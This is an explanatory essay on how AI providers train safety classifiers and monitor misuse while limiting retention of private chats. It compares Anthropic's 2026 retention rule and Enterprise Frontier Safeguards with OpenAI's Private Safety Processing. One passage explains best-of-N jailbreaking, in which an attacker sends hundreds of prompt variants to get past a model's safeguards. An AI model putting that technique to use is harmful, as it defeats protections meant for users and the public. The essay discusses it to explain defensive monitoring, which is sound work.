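Suppose Clio shows that more people are asking for help to impersonate a relative who urgently needs money. The safety team now knows about the scam, but a classifier learns from labelled texts, such as a full request marked "fraud" and a similar one marked "harmless". The summary leaves out the wording, the order of events and the excuses that the classifier must learn to recognise. The team also can't tell from the summary which people were attempting the scam and which were checking a message they had received.

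The team could use the summary to write a new rule, then have a model generate examples that break the rule and examples that comply with it. After training a classifier on these examples, the team could run it silently on live traffic and record only how often it would have acted. Real conversations would inform this process without entering a training set. The process is weakest where the model turns the summary into examples, because it has to guess any details of how fraudsters write that the summary left out.

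One compromise is to train a text generator on real chats with differential privacy, then train the classifier on the generator's output. Yue, Inan and colleagues (2023) tested this approach, largely on customer reviews, in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*. Classifiers trained on the generated text did nearly as well as classifiers trained privately on the real text. But each category of reviews had plenty of examples, so unusual cries for help would be a harder test.

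### The 2026 dispute over business data

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's prompts or replies after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered this arrangement to eligible businesses, and each request still passed through automated safety checks. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that checking one request at a time was no longer enough for its most capable models.

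From 9 June, businesses that used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applied the rule on every platform that offered these models, including other companies' clouds. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, existing zero-retention contracts did not exempt this traffic, and businesses could not opt out.

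Some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect that all 500 came from the same person.

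By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the conversations after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 despite these controls, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because that would have exposed its secret questions. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated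 attacks.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. In a second version, OpenAI stores the text but the customer holds the encryption keys. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation, for instance to appeal. According to The Next Web, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a flaw in a company's software and later about remote access. Either question could be ordinary research, but together they may suggest an attack.

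The next day, news came out that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September, the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Banks and law firms had asked for this because strict rules govern who may see some of their material. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

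The system is now in public beta. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported its arrival on 23 November. Its alerts contain neither prompts nor replies, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Customers who choose the new arrangement lose some services, including batch processing and Anthropic's hosted agents, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

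OpenAI's system has also moved beyond a preview, with documentation on how customers can set it up. The August promise now looks less absolute, because OpenAI reserves the right in that documentation to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. It may then keep their text in encrypted storage, with no human review unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged text and have people read it. This second arrangement is close to Anthropic's June rule, although Anthropic's rule covered everyone using the models and OpenAI's applies to selected customers.

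### May the stored text train a classifier?

In June it was unclear whether Anthropic would use the 30-day data to train safety classifiers. Forrester reported that Anthropic had promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose other than safety. But *Behold Mythos!* said Anthropic planned to use it to get better at handling malicious activity, which could include training a classifier. Anthropic now promises not to use retained API data for any "model training" without express permission, which on an ordinary reading covers classifiers too.

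The terms of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards rule out training either models or classifiers on the text, Pogorelec reports. Under a rule dating from March 2023, OpenAI does not train or improve its models on data that business customers send through its API unless they opt in, but the rule does not mention classifiers separately.

A bank can now use Anthropic's most capable models with an explicit promise that its flagged chats will not be used to train a classifier, but a person who opts out of training on her own account gets no such promise, because the safety exception still applies.

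These systems therefore replace real logs in enforcement but leave a gap in training data. If many business customers choose them, Anthropic will see fewer real examples of sophisticated attacks on companies, which are among the attacks it most wants to stop. It could ask customers to donate examples of confirmed attacks, much as companies already share samples of malicious software.

### "No employee reads it" and "no system reads it"

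All of these arrangements let software read the conversation. Encryption protects stored text, but the safety system has to decrypt it to check for an attack, and the chatbot has to read a prompt to answer it. The arrangements differ in where the text is stored afterwards and who else can see it.

| | Where the text stays | Whose software reads it | Who at the provider can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
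| Ordinary personal account | With the provider | The provider's | Authorised staff and contractors |
| Older zero retention | Normally nowhere after the reply | The provider's, during the request | Normally nobody |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or a cloud company | Automated safety systems | Approved reviewers, in limited cases |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | With the customer | Anthropic's or the cloud company's | Nobody |
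| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | With the customer | OpenAI's | Nobody |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | With OpenAI, encrypted | OpenAI's | Nobody, unless the law requires it |

The promise that nobody has access to private conversations has exceptions, such as images that OpenAI flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years even under zero retention. That clause does not distinguish between the older arrangement and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so a cautious customer would ask for its contract to specify how the clause applies. Anthropic also keeps classifier results under its zero-retention agreements, according to its help page.

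Keeping employees from reading conversations prevents gossip, recognition of users and snooping, which are serious risks for someone like the woman in the invented case. It protects less against a court order, a software fault or a change in what the system looks for. An alert can also be revealing without the text of the conversation. If a provider learns that a law firm's account triggered a severe warning about biological weapons, it has learned something sensitive about the firm or one of its clients.

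Customers also have to trust that the software does only what the provider promises. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks the design is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. He also points out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. It might store a list of scores instead of the full text, but that is still a record of what someone did.

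Special hardware could help verify which program reads stored chats. Before an iPhone sends a request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some of the phone's AI requests, it checks that the server is running software Apple has published for inspection. A chatbot provider could use a similar check. To ensure that no provider's system reads a chat, a user would have to run the model on her own computer, where the provider's safety systems would not protect her.

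### Could consumers have the same protection?

Axios reports that OpenAI's new system does not cover its consumer plans, from Free to Pro. Anthropic described its consumers as "unaffected" by the 30-day rule because it already kept their chats, but that is hardly a reason to give them less protection.

Some of the reasons are commercial. Every US bank that regulators class as globally important took part in Anthropic's discussions, and a bank that refuses to buy a product has far more influence than one unhappy subscriber. Many of these businesses are also legally required to keep other people's information confidential. Consumers who write about their own illnesses share the same kind of information, but they have no compliance department to insist on protecting it.

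There are practical reasons too, since a business has cloud storage, encryption keys and a security team. Above all, the business is usually a separate party from the employee or intruder who misuses the chatbot, so it makes sense to send it the alert. With a personal account, the provider would be alerting the suspected fraudster. Relying on business customers to investigate still has a weakness, because they can be dishonest too. OpenAI's design handles this better than customer alerts alone would, because OpenAI also receives a category and can close the account.

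For messages about suicide, the same difference helps the user. She is the right person to alert, and a helpline banner already does roughly that. A provider could show the banner, lock the chat with a key on her phone and keep it away from reviewers and training sets. If she later wanted to help improve the classifier, she could unlock the chat, edit it and donate it. She could lose access to the chat if she lost her phone, but messaging apps such as WhatsApp already offer encrypted backups with a password or recovery key.

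Misuse is much harder to handle this way. In the earlier example of a good classifier looking for rare harm, only about 8% of flagged chats were harmful. If nobody could review the flagged chats, a provider that closed accounts automatically would mostly punish innocent people. It could wait for several severe flags before acting, and let users appeal by releasing the conversation for review. But a novelist might then have to show a reviewer a private draft to recover her account.

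A threat against a named person creates a similar conflict. The provider might know only that a chat was classified as "violence, severe", which is far too little to justify calling the police. The provider could allow two authorised people to open such a chat together, keep a permanent log of the access, and notify the user later unless doing so would endanger someone. This would weaken the promise that nobody can read the chat, but it would still be a large improvement on giving hundreds of contractors access to ordinary chats.

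OpenAI's encrypted storage is probably the easiest of these designs to adapt, because consumers would not need their own cloud accounts. The provider could start with people who choose temporary chats, since they have already shown that they don't need a permanent history.

### Which uses of real logs can each method replace?

| Use of real conversations | Best substitute | What the provider would still need |
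|---|---|---|
| Training a weapons classifier | Synthetic examples and paid attackers | Live traffic to set the threshold |
| Training a suicide-risk classifier | Donated chats, extended with synthetic ones | A check on how donors differ from other users |
| Teaching the chatbot better replies | Prompts and replies written by clinicians | Some real chats that went wrong over many turns |
| Discovering a common new scam | Aggregate analysis | Software access to conversations |
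| Estimating how many users are in crisis | Private counts from an automated scan | A labelled sample to correct the classifier's errors |
| Measuring false alarms | A silent trial on live traffic | People to judge some of the flags |
| Catching an attack across many requests | Automated monitoring of customer-held storage | Temporary storage and someone to investigate |
| Finding cases that a classifier missed | Donations and users' complaints, but these are weak | A way to search unflagged chats |

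A provider that tried these substitutes first could greatly reduce the number of private chats in its training sets. It would reduce scanning by less, because aggregate analysis, private counts and misuse monitoring all need software to process real conversations.

Real examples of cases that a safety classifier missed are the hardest data to replace. A synthetic test contains only the failures its designers imagined, and a user whose crisis went unnoticed may never complain. One option is to have a slower, more accurate model rescan unflagged chats before the provider deletes them. If the two models classify a chat differently, the provider could ask the user a few weeks later whether a reviewer may read it. Some people would refuse, and a few might find the question upsetting, so clinicians should help word the request. But the provider would find at least some of its failures without having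 reviewers read the chats of people who had said no.
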